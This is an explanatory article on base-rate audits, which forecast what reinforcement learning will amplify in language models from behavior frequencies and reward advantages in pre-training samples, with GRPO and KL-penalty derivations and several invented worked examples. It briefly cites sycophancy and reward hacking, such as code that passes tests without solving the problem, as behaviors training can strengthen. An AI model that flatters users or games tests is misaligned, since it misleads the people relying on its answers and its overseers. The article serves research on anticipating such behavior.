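# Predicting what reinforcement learning will amplify from behavior frequencies in base-model samples

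## What is being predicted, and from which samples?

In a base-rate audit, researchers measure how often a language model shows certain behaviors before reinforcement learning, and use the frequencies to forecast which ones training will strengthen. They sample hundreds or thousands of responses and count how many show each behavior, such as checking an answer, hedging, flattering the user, or writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Sampling takes much less compute than this training, and developers want to know before a long run whether the reward favors a behavior like flattery. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs, according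 to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

The hope of forecasting what reinforcement learning will amplify comes from a view of training that Lambert calls elicitation. On this view, most of a finished model's potential is present after the first and largest stage of training, and later stages draw it out by amplifying what is useful. The budget of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is consistent with this, with about 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for the model it was built on. But Lambert expects the view to hold only for fairly light training recipes, and developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning than they did when R1 was trained. An audit that works on a small academic run may therefore not work on the largest ones.

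### Base models and rollouts

That first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. A base model is a language model after pretraining and before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It continues the text it is given. In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

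A rollout is one complete response from the model, including any reasoning and tool use. The same prompt can produce many different rollouts because, at each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and a sampling program draws one. The temperature controls how strongly the sampling favors likely tokens. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs should give the same text. At 1, it draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, and above 1, it draws unlikely tokens more often than those probabilities would imply. A behavior's base rate is the fraction of rollouts that show it. This rate depends on the prompts and sampling settings, so it is hard to interpret without them.

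The prompt template matters at least as much as the temperature. A template is fixed text that surrounds the question, such as a sentence explaining that a user asks and an assistant answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the same math questions with and without templates, at a temperature of effectively zero. Over five benchmarks, it averaged 38.2 percent with the bare question, 26.5 percent with the Qwen-Math template, and 0.0 percent with the template from DeepSeek's R1 work. Anyone who had sampled only with the R1 template would have concluded that the model could not do mathematics. The bare question is not a neutral choice either, because the Llama and DeepSeek base models in the same study answered more often with the R1 template than without one. It therefore makes sense to audit a base model with the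 template that training will use.

### One step of training

The simplest reward is a rule that a program can check. Liu and colleagues gave a rollout a reward of 1 if it contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This rule does not score how the model reached the answer, so any change in the model's habits is a by-product of rewarding correct answers.

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a common way to turn these scores into training. Its inventors described it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where a second neural network supplied the scores, but the arithmetic is the same with a rule. The algorithm samples a group of rollouts for one problem and compares each with the rest of its group. The score that results is the rollout's advantage:

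$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Take eight rollouts, the default group size in a popular training library according to Mintlify's *grpo trainer* page, and suppose that two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The algorithm then pushes the model toward the two correct rollouts and away from the six wrong ones, in proportion to those numbers. (The full method also caps how far one update can go.)

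In this version of GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so everything else in a correct rollout becomes more likely along with the answer. Suppose both correct rollouts open by praising the question, and one wrong rollout does too. The three rollouts with praise have an average advantage of about +0.96 and the other five have −0.58, so this step makes praise more likely even though it didn't help solve the problem. Over thousands of problems, such coincidences mostly cancel. Training consistently amplifies behaviors with a reward advantage, meaning that rollouts with the behavior receive more reward than rollouts without it on the same prompts.

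If all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and no rollout is reinforced or discouraged. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation lists the share of samples in such groups among the quantities the library logs. If the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, only about 8 percent of groups of eight will contain a success, so most of the computing used on that problem teaches the model nothing.

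Liu and colleagues argue against dividing by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. Without that division, the advantages in the worked group would be +0.75 and −0.25, which differ in size from the earlier values but have the same signs.

A bigger complication is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes the model as its output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the one on which reinforcement learning began. A strong penalty can stop a rewarded behavior from fully replacing the alternatives. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained one small model under a weak penalty and again under one ten times as strong. The model soon wrote all its solutions in a single style under the weak penalty, whereas it kept some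 in another style under the strong one and reached about the same accuracy on a single try. Many current runs have no KL penalty. Hugging Face sets it to zero by default and describes leaving it out as common practice.

Developers often add a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model learns to imitate example responses by the same next-token prediction as in pretraining, but on text that shows an instruction and a good reply. Most models learn to answer the question about France at this stage. They can also pick up the habits of the people or models that wrote the examples.

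### Four forecasts that people run together

"Predicting what reinforcement learning will do" can mean any of these:

- whether training will raise the score at all;
- whether a given behavior will become more or less common;
- how far its frequency will move;
- how soon.

A count can lead to a correct forecast about the score and a wrong one about a behavior, as an invented example shows. A developer samples 1,000 rollouts on algebra problems of similar difficulty. The model checks its answer in 300 of them, and 30 of those are correct. It does not check in the other 700, and 210 of those are correct. This model checks badly and changes right answers to wrong ones. Overall, 24 percent of the rollouts are correct, so most groups will contain both successes and failures, and the developer correctly forecasts that the score will rise. The developer also forecasts that checking will increase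 because it is already common. Instead, training makes it less common, because rollouts with checking receive an average reward of 0.10, compared with 0.30 for those without it.

Even if the developer had also compared the rewards and correctly predicted the direction of change, it would still be unclear whether checking would settle at 20 percent of rollouts or vanish. That depends on the KL penalty, the length of the run, and whether the model learns to check properly during training, in which case the reward advantage could change sign partway through.

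Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score only if the model sometimes solves the training problems, and sampling on other problems can miss those successes. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on strings of digits separately, then asked them to apply both in sequence. Before reinforcement learning, none of the three solved any of 150 test problems in 64 tries each. Two stayed at zero after training, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, succeeded on 48 percent of its attempts on average. Qu later found in the logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began. The initial check had missed this because it used the test problems.

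A count alone can't show whether a behavior will become more or less common either, because that also depends on the reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combined a misbehavior's prevalence before reinforcement learning with its advantage under the reward. It reports that this predicted whether the misbehavior would grow or shrink as the reward function changed. The forecast could reverse even if the starting model, and therefore the prevalence, stayed the same.

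Predicting how much training will change a behavior is harder. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each of three templates, under which its average score before training was 7.9, 24.2 or 33.1 percent. With suitable training problems, all three versions ended near 40 percent, and the one that started lowest gained the most. The starting score would therefore have been a poor guide to the final one.

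A count made before training is not enough to predict when a behavior will change. The Beam developers' growth equation also needed a learning constant for their recipe, which they got by fitting it to a completed run. A team with a new recipe and no earlier run to fit could perhaps forecast whether a behavior will become more or less common, but would struggle to predict when.

### Which model did the rollouts come from?

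The starting checkpoint is the model on which reinforcement learning begins. It may be the base model, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where the developers skipped SFT. More often it is a fine-tuned version, which can give very different counts of the same behavior. In Qu's experiment, Qwen3-1.7B never combined the two string operations correctly on the test problems after learning them separately. After fine-tuning on 100 worked combinations, it succeeded in 6.4 percent of rollouts, and after 300, in 75.1 percent. The same reinforcement learning then brought the three checkpoints' success rates to 0, 45.2 and 98.8 percent. Someone who sampled only the first checkpoint would have predicted no gain for any of them.

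Fine-tuning can raise or lower a base rate to almost any level, and some researchers use it to do so. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned one version of each model to produce a target string more often and another to almost never produce it, in order to isolate the effect of the starting probability.

The stage at which reinforcement learning starts also seems to change its effect. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to a pretraining checkpoint, and the model improved both with one attempt per problem and with 32. When SFT came first, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened the model, concentrating its probability on solutions it already produced. A forecasting rule developed on one of these pipelines needs to be tested again on the other.

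The label "base" is not a reliable guide to a model's earlier training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, among its "base" models, where "base" means the model before the experimenters' own changes. Even a true base model may have been trained on a good deal of question-and-answer text. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer every question without a template, and they suspect that the pretraining data contained questions joined to their answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often under the same conditions, which they took as a sign that it is a nearly pure base model.

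A forecast should name the exact checkpoint, the prompts, the template and the temperature. For most purposes, the samples should come from the checkpoint where RL starts, because its rollouts are the first to be scored in training. Counts from the underlying base model help show whether a behavior came from pretraining or from the fine-tuning examples.

### Two hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that reinforcement learning amplifies common behaviors. If so, an auditor only needs to count how often each behavior appears in base-model samples, and can expect the most frequent ones to increase. The rival hypothesis is that reinforcement learning amplifies rewarded behaviors, provided they occur at all. In that case, a behavior in 2 percent of samples can overtake one in 60 percent, and counts without rewards could badly mislead the auditor.

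The frequency and reward hypotheses often make the same prediction, because a model's most common behavior is often also one that works. Cases where the common behavior earns less reward than a rarer one can tell the hypotheses apart. Zhao and colleagues looked for such cases among styles of mathematical solution and found mixed results. The GRPO update gives some reason to favor the reward hypothesis, at least for predicting whether a behavior becomes more or less likely, because the sign of each rollout's update depends on how its reward compares with the rest of its group. Frequency still matters because a behavior that appears in more rollouts gets more updates.

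Requiring only that a behavior appear at all in the samples is also too weak. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) trained very small language models from scratch on a puzzle game in which the right action was sometimes rare. Each run learned the action everywhere or not at all. The expected number of groups in which the action won predicted the outcome, and about 35 such groups gave a run even odds of learning it. The threshold varied with the learning rate and other training details, but one successful rollout was far from enough.

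## Why should the starting frequency matter, and what else must be known?

To forecast how much a behavior will grow, an auditor needs the behavior's base rate, its reward advantage, and some account of how training combines the two. Forecasting is easiest when training uses a KL penalty, because the optimal policy then has an exact formula.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let P₀(y) be the probability that the starting checkpoint produces rollout y for a given prompt, r(y) the reward for that rollout, and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for a new distribution P that makes this quantity as large as possible:

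$$\sum_y P(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which grows as P moves away from P₀. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves the problem in a few lines. Add a term λ(ΣP(y) − 1), which keeps the probabilities summing to 1, then differentiate with respect to each P(y) and set the result to zero:

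$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for P(y) gives

$$P^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum is therefore the starting distribution with each rollout reweighted by exp(reward/β). If a rollout has zero probability at the start, it stays at zero however much reward it would earn.

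A behavior covers many rollouts, so its new frequency is the sum of their new probabilities. Let p be the base rate, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) over starting rollouts that show the behavior, and m₀ the same average over those that don't. Then

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

A behavior's base rate gives its starting odds, which training multiplies by a factor that depends on the rewards. If training triples the odds, a behavior at 50 percent rises to 75 percent, while one at 1 percent rises only to 2.9 percent.

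With a right-or-wrong reward, m₁ equals 1 + s₁(e^{1/β} − 1), where s₁ is the success rate of rollouts with the behavior. m₀ has the same form, with the success rate s₀ of rollouts without it. A strong penalty keeps both numbers close to 1, so little changes. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, e^{1/β} grows without bound and the multiplier m₁/m₀ approaches s₁/s₀. In that limit, the optimum contains only correct rollouts, in their starting proportions, so a behavior's final share equals its share of the correct starting rollouts.

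An invented example shows how much this limits a rare behavior. A model has three ways of attacking a kind of problem:

| Habit | Base rate | Success rate | Base rate × success rate | Share among correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates directly | 68% | 0.38 | 0.258 | 65.2% |
| Tries cases | 30% | 0.40 | 0.120 | 30.3% |
| Works backward | 2% | 0.90 | 0.018 | 4.5% |

Working backward succeeds more than twice as often as the alternatives, and its odds rise by a factor of 2.3. But its starting frequency is so low that it reaches only about 4.5 percent, so anyone predicting from success rates alone would have wrongly expected it to become the most common approach.

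The result also holds for GRPO with a KL penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), the optimum at each iteration has the same form, with GRPO's normalized advantage in place of the raw reward. All correct rollouts for a prompt have the same advantage, so the normalization changes their weight relative to incorrect rollouts but not the proportions among the correct ones.

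There is a catch, and it is a big one. The formula assumes that training can remove the failed rollouts of each habit separately. At the limit, direct calculation succeeds every time, so the model has no reason left to prefer working backward. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, make the opposite assumption. In their theory the model first picks a habit and then produces an answer, and each habit's success rate s never changes. The optimum is then

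$$P^*(\text{habit}) \propto P_0(\text{habit})\,e^{s/\beta}$$

As the penalty approaches zero, the probability of the habit with the highest success rate approaches 100 percent, provided its base rate is above zero. With β = 0.1 and the same counts and success rates, working backward gets 78 percent of the probability under this formula and 4.5 percent under the earlier one. Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a typical β in practice, and at that value their formula gives working backward practically all the probability.

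Huang, Xu and Li (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* for groups of rollouts that training reinforces together. When the best group's lead in reward is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all of its probability on that group. Their analysis depends on the same assumption, that each group's reward is fixed.

Some patchy evidence suggests that each habit's success rate stays fixed during reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuned checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning on number puzzles, long sums and hard math problems. To measure a habit's success rate, they gave the model the opening of a response that already followed the habit and let it finish. On the number puzzles, the rates barely moved while the mix of habits shifted a lot. On the other tasks, the rates held steady only sometimes. Some change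 is unsurprising, since a model trained on algebra for thousands of steps could well get better at it.

*SAGE* (2026) counted reasoning patterns by keyword in correct solutions only. If the share-among-correct limit held exactly, GRPO should not have changed those frequencies. Instead, patterns that were already dominant, such as setting up explicit constraints, became substantially more common. Proof by contradiction was extremely rare before and after training. The trained model also solves new problems, which may suit different methods, and this could explain some of the change. Still, the result suggests that a habit's share among correct rollouts is a reasonable first guess at how common it will be after training, but not a reliable prediction.

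### How fast a behavior grows without the penalty

Without a KL penalty, there is no single optimum, because any mixture of habits that always succeed earns full reward. The final mixture depends on the path the model takes and on when the developers stop, so the forecast needs a rule for how each habit's frequency grows during training.

Log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), are a convenient scale for a behavior's current frequency, π. They are 0 at 50 percent, −4.6 at 1 percent and −9.2 at 0.01 percent.

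The optimistic law comes from population genetics. Biologists use the replicator equation to describe types of organism that reproduce at different rates. As *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) puts it, the rate of change of a type's log-probability equals its excess fitness, meaning its fitness minus the population average. The same work credits Börgers and Sarin, and Sato and Crutchfield, with showing that these equations also describe agents that learn by trial and error. For a behavior with a fixed reward advantage Δ over its absence, the equation becomes

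$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \Delta$$

The log-odds rise at a constant rate, so in a given time the odds of a behavior at 0.01 percent grow by the same factor as the odds of one at 10 percent. The solution is Chen and colleagues' formula with training time t in place of 1/β. A training method would follow this law if it took many small steps, each with a KL penalty measured from the latest model, and if the success rates stayed fixed.

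Ordinary policy gradient is less kind to rare behaviors. Suppose the model stores one adjustable score for each outcome and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what exact gradient ascent on the average reward does to any two outcomes i and j:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \pi_i a_i - \pi_j a_j$$

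Here the advantage aᵢ is the reward of outcome i minus the current average reward. The equation multiplies each advantage by the outcome's frequency because the model learns about an outcome in proportion to how often it produces that outcome. With two outcomes, the behavior and its absence, the advantages are (1 − π)Δ and −πΔ, and the right-hand side simplifies to 2π(1 − π)Δ. Growth is then about 25 times slower when the behavior's frequency is 1 percent than when it is 50 percent.

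The difference between the laws shows up in how long a behavior takes to reach 50 percent from a base rate of p. At a constant rate, the time is the distance in log-odds divided by Δ:

$$T = \frac{1}{\Delta}\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Starting at 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent doubles this, from 4.6/Δ to 9.2/Δ. Under the softmax law, integrating gives

$$T = \frac{1}{2\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{1-p} + 2\log\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

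The bracket equals about 108 for a start at 1 percent and about 10,017 for a start at 0.01 percent, so the wait is about 93 times as long from the lower start. Almost all of the wait comes from the 1/p term, so the behavior stays too rare for most people to notice for nearly all of that time.

### What GRPO's normalization changes

Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that training with right-or-wrong rewards maximizes the probability of a correct answer, q, when GRPO's division by the standard deviation is left out. With the division, in the limit of very large groups, training maximizes 2·arcsin(√q). The slope of this function, 1/√(q(1 − q)), is large when q is near 0 or 1, which explains the extra weight on very hard and very easy problems that Liu and colleagues object to.

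In the extreme case, every rollout with the behavior succeeds and every other rollout fails. The growth rate is then proportional to π(1 − π)/√(π(1 − π)) = √(π(1 − π)), and the delay falls from about 93-fold to about 10-fold. But this needs groups large enough for the measured standard deviation to match the true one. In a group of eight with a single success, that success has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, whether the behavior's frequency is 1 percent or 0.01 percent, so the extra weight stops growing as the behavior gets rarer.

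| Update | Growth of log-odds proportional to | Delay from starting at 0.01% instead of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | a constant | 2 times |
| Softmax policy gradient | π(1 − π) | 93 times |
| GRPO, very large groups | √(π(1 − π)) | 10 times |
| GRPO, groups of eight | roughly π while π is small | 87 times |

The value for groups of eight comes from the same calculation, using Davis and Recht's finite-group formula. They also note that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would make the target close to the log-odds of success. With very large groups, this change would restore the replicator's constant rate.

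Even the tenfold figure overstates how much GRPO helps most behaviors, because the division depends on the spread of rewards, not on how rare a behavior is. In the three-habit example, about 40 percent of all rollouts succeed, so the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.49. Dividing by it roughly doubles every update, including those for direct calculation, so working backward is still held back by its rarity.

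Changing the update rule can't fully avoid the sampling needed to find rare successes. Davis and Recht consider a method in which the developer samples answers to a problem until a set number are correct, then trains on those. This is gradient ascent on log q, where q is the probability of a correct answer, and under it even very rare successes grow at a nearly constant rate per update. But each success used in an update takes about 1/q rollouts to find, so the extra sampling offsets the reduction in updates.

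Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a more general result for a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the last layer and each prompt has one correct response. If the model that generates the samples gives that response a probability of α, the number of scored rollouts needed grows in proportion to 1/α, apart from a separate term for the desired final accuracy. Their variants of policy gradient come close to the best possible worst-case dependence on α. If the starting model does no better than random guessing over tokens, 1/α grows exponentially with the length of the response. In their simulations, correct responses with initial probabilities near zero stayed there when the reward covered only the final answer, but became more likely when a reward model checked each token. Real models share far more between problems than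 this one does, but the result is still a reason not to treat the replicator equation's predictions as guaranteed.

### When a common habit gets there first

Audits need to consider a behavior's advantage as well as its frequency, because under the softmax equation its early push is its frequency times its advantage over the current average. In the three-habit example, the average success rate is 0.396. Working backward has a push of 0.02 × 0.504, or about 0.010, and trying cases has a push of 0.30 × 0.004, or about 0.001. Working backward therefore has the larger push, even though it is fifteen times rarer.

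Suppose instead that trying cases succeeds 60 percent of the time, not 40. The average rises to 0.456. The push for trying cases is 0.043 and the push for working backward is 0.009, so trying cases pulls ahead. As it spreads, the average climbs toward 0.60, and working backward's advantage over the average shrinks from 0.44 toward 0.30. The second-best habit therefore slows the growth of the best one, and a developer who stopped the run at this stage would see trying cases in the lead.

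Chen and colleagues call this period entanglement. They prove that training finds the best habit quickly if the model's overall success rate exceeds the success rate of every other habit. If the second-best habit's success rate is above the overall rate, the training time they can guarantee grows faster than exponentially in a ratio that gets large when the best habit is rare. The ratio is 6 in their illustration and 35 in the altered example above. This guarantee is an upper limit, so the actual delay may be shorter. They saw both patterns when they trained checkpoints with different fine-tuning on long sums. Some runs converged at once and others struggled first. They suggest fine-tuning on good examples before reinforcement learning, which in their theory works by raising the base rate of the best habit.

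Frequency can matter even among behaviors that earn equal reward. Two equally rewarded behaviors keep their original ratio under the replicator equation, but under the softmax equation the ratio shifts toward the more common one as long as worse alternatives remain. If every outcome earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and no probabilities would change. Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train a small agent on a grid with four equally rewarding regions, and it put most of its probability on one of them. When they divided each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group, which removes the frequency factor, the agent covered all four. This fits the softmax equation, but random variation between small groups could also make one region dominate, and the experiment used a toy task rather than a language model. Measured takeoff times for rewarded hacks are a more direct way to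 choose between the equations.

### Why a common behavior can stay put

A behavior's frequency doesn't push it anywhere if it earns no more reward than its absence. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state this as a theorem about covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let g be 1 for rollouts with the behavior and 0 for the rest. At the optimum under a KL penalty, with β as the penalty strength, the change in the behavior's frequency on a prompt is exactly

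$$p^* - p = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}\!\left(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

The covariance is over rollouts from the starting model. When the penalty is strong and training moves the model only slightly, the change simplifies to approximately

$$p^* - p \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(g, r) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

where the last bracket is the reward advantage. The direction depends only on the sign of this advantage. The base rate enters through p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and about 0.02 at 2 percent. With equal reward advantages, a behavior at 50 percent therefore gains almost 13 times as many percentage points as one at 2 percent. A behavior at 98 percent has as little room to move as one at 2 percent, because the model rarely produces the alternative.

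Suppose that 90 percent of a model's rollouts begin by restating the question, and that rollouts succeed 40 percent of the time whether or not they do this. The covariance between restating and success is zero, so the theorem predicts that restating will stay at 90 percent. Both growth laws give the same result because Δ is zero. The hypothesis that training amplifies whatever is common predicts a rise, so behaviors like this are good test cases for an audit.

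The comparison has to be between rollouts on the same prompt. Suppose that on hard problems, a model hedges in 80 percent of rollouts and has a 20 percent success rate overall, while on easy problems it hedges in 20 percent and has an 80 percent success rate. Suppose also that hedging makes no difference to success on any given prompt, so the covariance between the two is zero on every prompt. If the auditor pools equal numbers of hard and easy rollouts, hedged rollouts still succeed 32 percent of the time and unhedged ones 68 percent, which looks like a large penalty for hedging.

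With a right-or-wrong reward, comparing average rewards correctly predicts whether a behavior becomes more or less common at any penalty strength, but the comparison can fail when the reward is a score on a scale. Suppose a behavior earns 5 points in a tenth of its rollouts and nothing in the rest, while rollouts without it always earn 1 point. The behavior's average is only 0.5, which suggests that it will become rarer. At the optimum for β = 10 it does, but for β = 1 the few high scores dominate m₁, and the behavior's odds rise almost sixfold. An auditor working with a graded reward should therefore look at the upper end of the scores as well as their mean.

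Shapira and colleagues also treat best-of-N selection, in which one samples N rollouts and keeps the one with the highest reward, without training the model. Let U(y) be the fraction of the starting model's rollouts that score no higher than y. If no two rollouts tie, the change in the behavior's frequency is

$$N\,\text{Cov}\!\left(g,\;U^{N-1}\right)$$

With N = 16, best-of-N selection multiplies the probability of a rollout at the 99th percentile of reward by about 14 and nearly eliminates one at the median. Behaviors overrepresented among the top-scoring rollouts become more common. A right-or-wrong reward needs separate treatment because it often produces ties. Selection then picks at random among the correct rollouts, if there are any. The share of rollouts that work backward rises from 2 percent to 3.0 percent with two samples and to 4.5 percent with eight, where it levels off at the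 same share reached as the KL penalty approaches zero.

Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest, lets an auditor approximate training with little compute. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues measured whether a reward model scored agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They then increased N, sampling from an instruction-tuned model. Agreement became more common on prompts where the reward model favored it and less common on the others. The result is more impressive because they had measured the reward difference on responses from a different model. But the split by prompt tested only selection, so it leaves open what happens when training changes a model's weights and, with them, its samples.

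### Whether the behavior turns up in a group

These formulas treat frequencies as smooth quantities. An actual training step sees a handful of rollouts. If the behavior appears in a fraction p of rollouts on a prompt, the chance that a group of G contains it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

because (1 − p)^G is the chance that all G rollouts lack it.

| Frequency on the prompt | Group of 8 | Group of 64 |
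|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.9% | 72.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.64% |

For rare behaviors, the chance that a group contains the behavior is close to G × p, where G is the number of rollouts in the group and p is the behavior's frequency. A group of 64 is about eight times as likely to contain the behavior as a group of eight, but it also requires eight times as many rollouts. How often the behavior appears during training therefore depends mainly on the total number of rollouts. The run in the *Beam Model Technical Report* generated over 100 million rollouts, so a one-in-a-million behavior would have appeared about 100 times if its frequency had never changed. In a small academic run, the same behavior would probably never occur.

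For GRPO to amplify a behavior, some rollouts in a group must show it and others must lack it, so that the two can be compared, and the group's rewards must differ. Working backward appears with a correct answer in 1.8 percent of rollouts, so about 13.5 percent of groups of eight contain such a rollout, and nearly all of those groups also contain a failure. If working backward appeared at the same frequency but succeeded only as often as the other habits, GRPO would not amplify it.

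The formula must also use the frequency on each prompt, because an average can mislead. A behavior that occurs in 1 percent of rollouts overall will appear in 7.7 percent of groups of eight if it is equally likely on every prompt. If it instead occurs half the time on 2 percent of the prompts and never on the rest, it will appear in only 2 percent of groups. But almost all of those groups will also contain alternatives to it, so training could amplify it quickly on the prompts where it already occurs, though it might not then spread to others.

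### What the formulas assume

The growth laws hold the reward advantage fixed, and it can move in either direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) calculates the expected GRPO advantage of a rollout with sound reasoning, for large groups, as

$$\frac{(1-\pi)(s_1-s_0)}{\sigma}$$

where π is the frequency of sound reasoning, s₁ and s₀ are the success rates with and without it, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. It argues that the gap s₁ − s₀ widens during training, because sound reasoning becomes more reliable and lucky guesses become rarer. Growth would then speed up and the forecast would come out too slow. This seems plausible for sound reasoning, where the alternative is by definition flawed. It is less plausible for a choice between two workable methods. If direct calculation improved from 0.38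 to 0.80 during training, working backward's advantage over it would fall from 0.52 to 0.10. A second measurement partway through the run would catch either change.

Treating behaviors as independent is a stronger assumption. In the softmax example each outcome has its own score, but a language model produces everything with the same weights, so an update on one rollout also changes the probabilities of others. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coupling kernel. For each rollout i they compute Uᵢ, the direction in which a change in the weights would most increase its log-probability. If training then updates the model on rollout j, with advantage Aⱼ and learning rate η, the log-probability of rollout i changes by about

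$$\eta\,A_j\,K_{ij}, \qquad K_{ij} = U_i^{\top}U_j$$

When Kᵢⱼ is positive, rewarding j also makes i more likely. When it is negative, rewarding j makes i less likely, and when it is near zero, the two barely affect each other. The growth equation derived for GRPO and two related algorithms resembles the replicator equation, but its fitness term is a sum over other rollouts, weighted by their frequencies and by K. If each rollout affected only itself, its growth rate would depend on its own frequency, as in the softmax law. A rare behavior that shares much of its machinery with a common, rewarded one could start growing rapidly long before the 1/p estimate suggests.

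Huang and colleagues measured K on correct MATH-500 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, after another model had sorted the solutions by method. Pairs of solutions that used the same method were much more positively coupled than pairs that used different methods, whose coupling was weak or negative. This gives some support to treating solution methods as separate competitors. It is weaker evidence about checking, hedging or flattery, which can occur alongside any method and may well rise or fall together.

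The remaining assumption is that training on one prompt doesn't affect behavior on others. The covariance theorem treats each prompt as a separate problem with its own optimum, whereas Huang and colleagues' fitness term averages over the whole training set. They point out that a correct but specialized strategy can therefore become less frequent even on problems where it works. For example, a behavior might have a reward advantage of +0.3 on a tenth of the prompts and −0.1 on the rest. If updates carried over equally between all prompts, its average advantage would be −0.06 and it would decline everywhere. An auditor who had sampled only the favorable tenth would have predicted an increase. The audit prompts therefore need to match the mix of problems that the developer will train on.

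## How is a base-rate audit carried out?

An audit takes both the base rate and the reward advantage from one set of rollouts, sampled before training. The steps are:

1. Define the behavior.
2. Draw prompts from the problems planned for training.
3. Fix the template, temperature and length limit, then sample several rollouts per prompt.
4. Label each rollout as showing the behavior or not.
5. Score the same rollouts with the planned reward.
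6. Write down the forecast before training starts.

None of this is difficult, but the choice of template or labeling method can change the count severalfold.

### Defining the behavior

A definition is good enough when two people who label the same rollouts separately mostly agree. Overall agreement is a poor test for rare behaviors. Two people who each mark 2 percent of rollouts at random will agree on 96 percent of them, because both leave nearly everything unmarked. A more informative measure is the share of rollouts marked by both people, out of those marked by at least one.

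Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, defined four reasoning habits that later studies have also counted: verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that is failing), subgoal setting (breaking a problem into smaller steps) and backward chaining (reasoning from the desired answer back to the given numbers). For each rollout, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to count the distinct occurrences of each habit, using a separate question with examples for each one. Their description of the method includes no comparison with human labels.

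This produces an average number of occurrences per rollout, but the growth laws require the base rate. If one rollout in ten contains ten checks and the others contain none, the average is 1 and the base rate is 10 percent. If every rollout contains one check, the average is still 1, but the base rate is 100 percent.

The definition also has to work on the trained model, which may write differently. Gandhi and colleagues noticed that early in training, Qwen-2.5-3B wrote that a result was too high. Later it tried combinations until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures. An auditor who counts only written remarks would report that checking had declined, while one who also counts silent trial and error might report no change.

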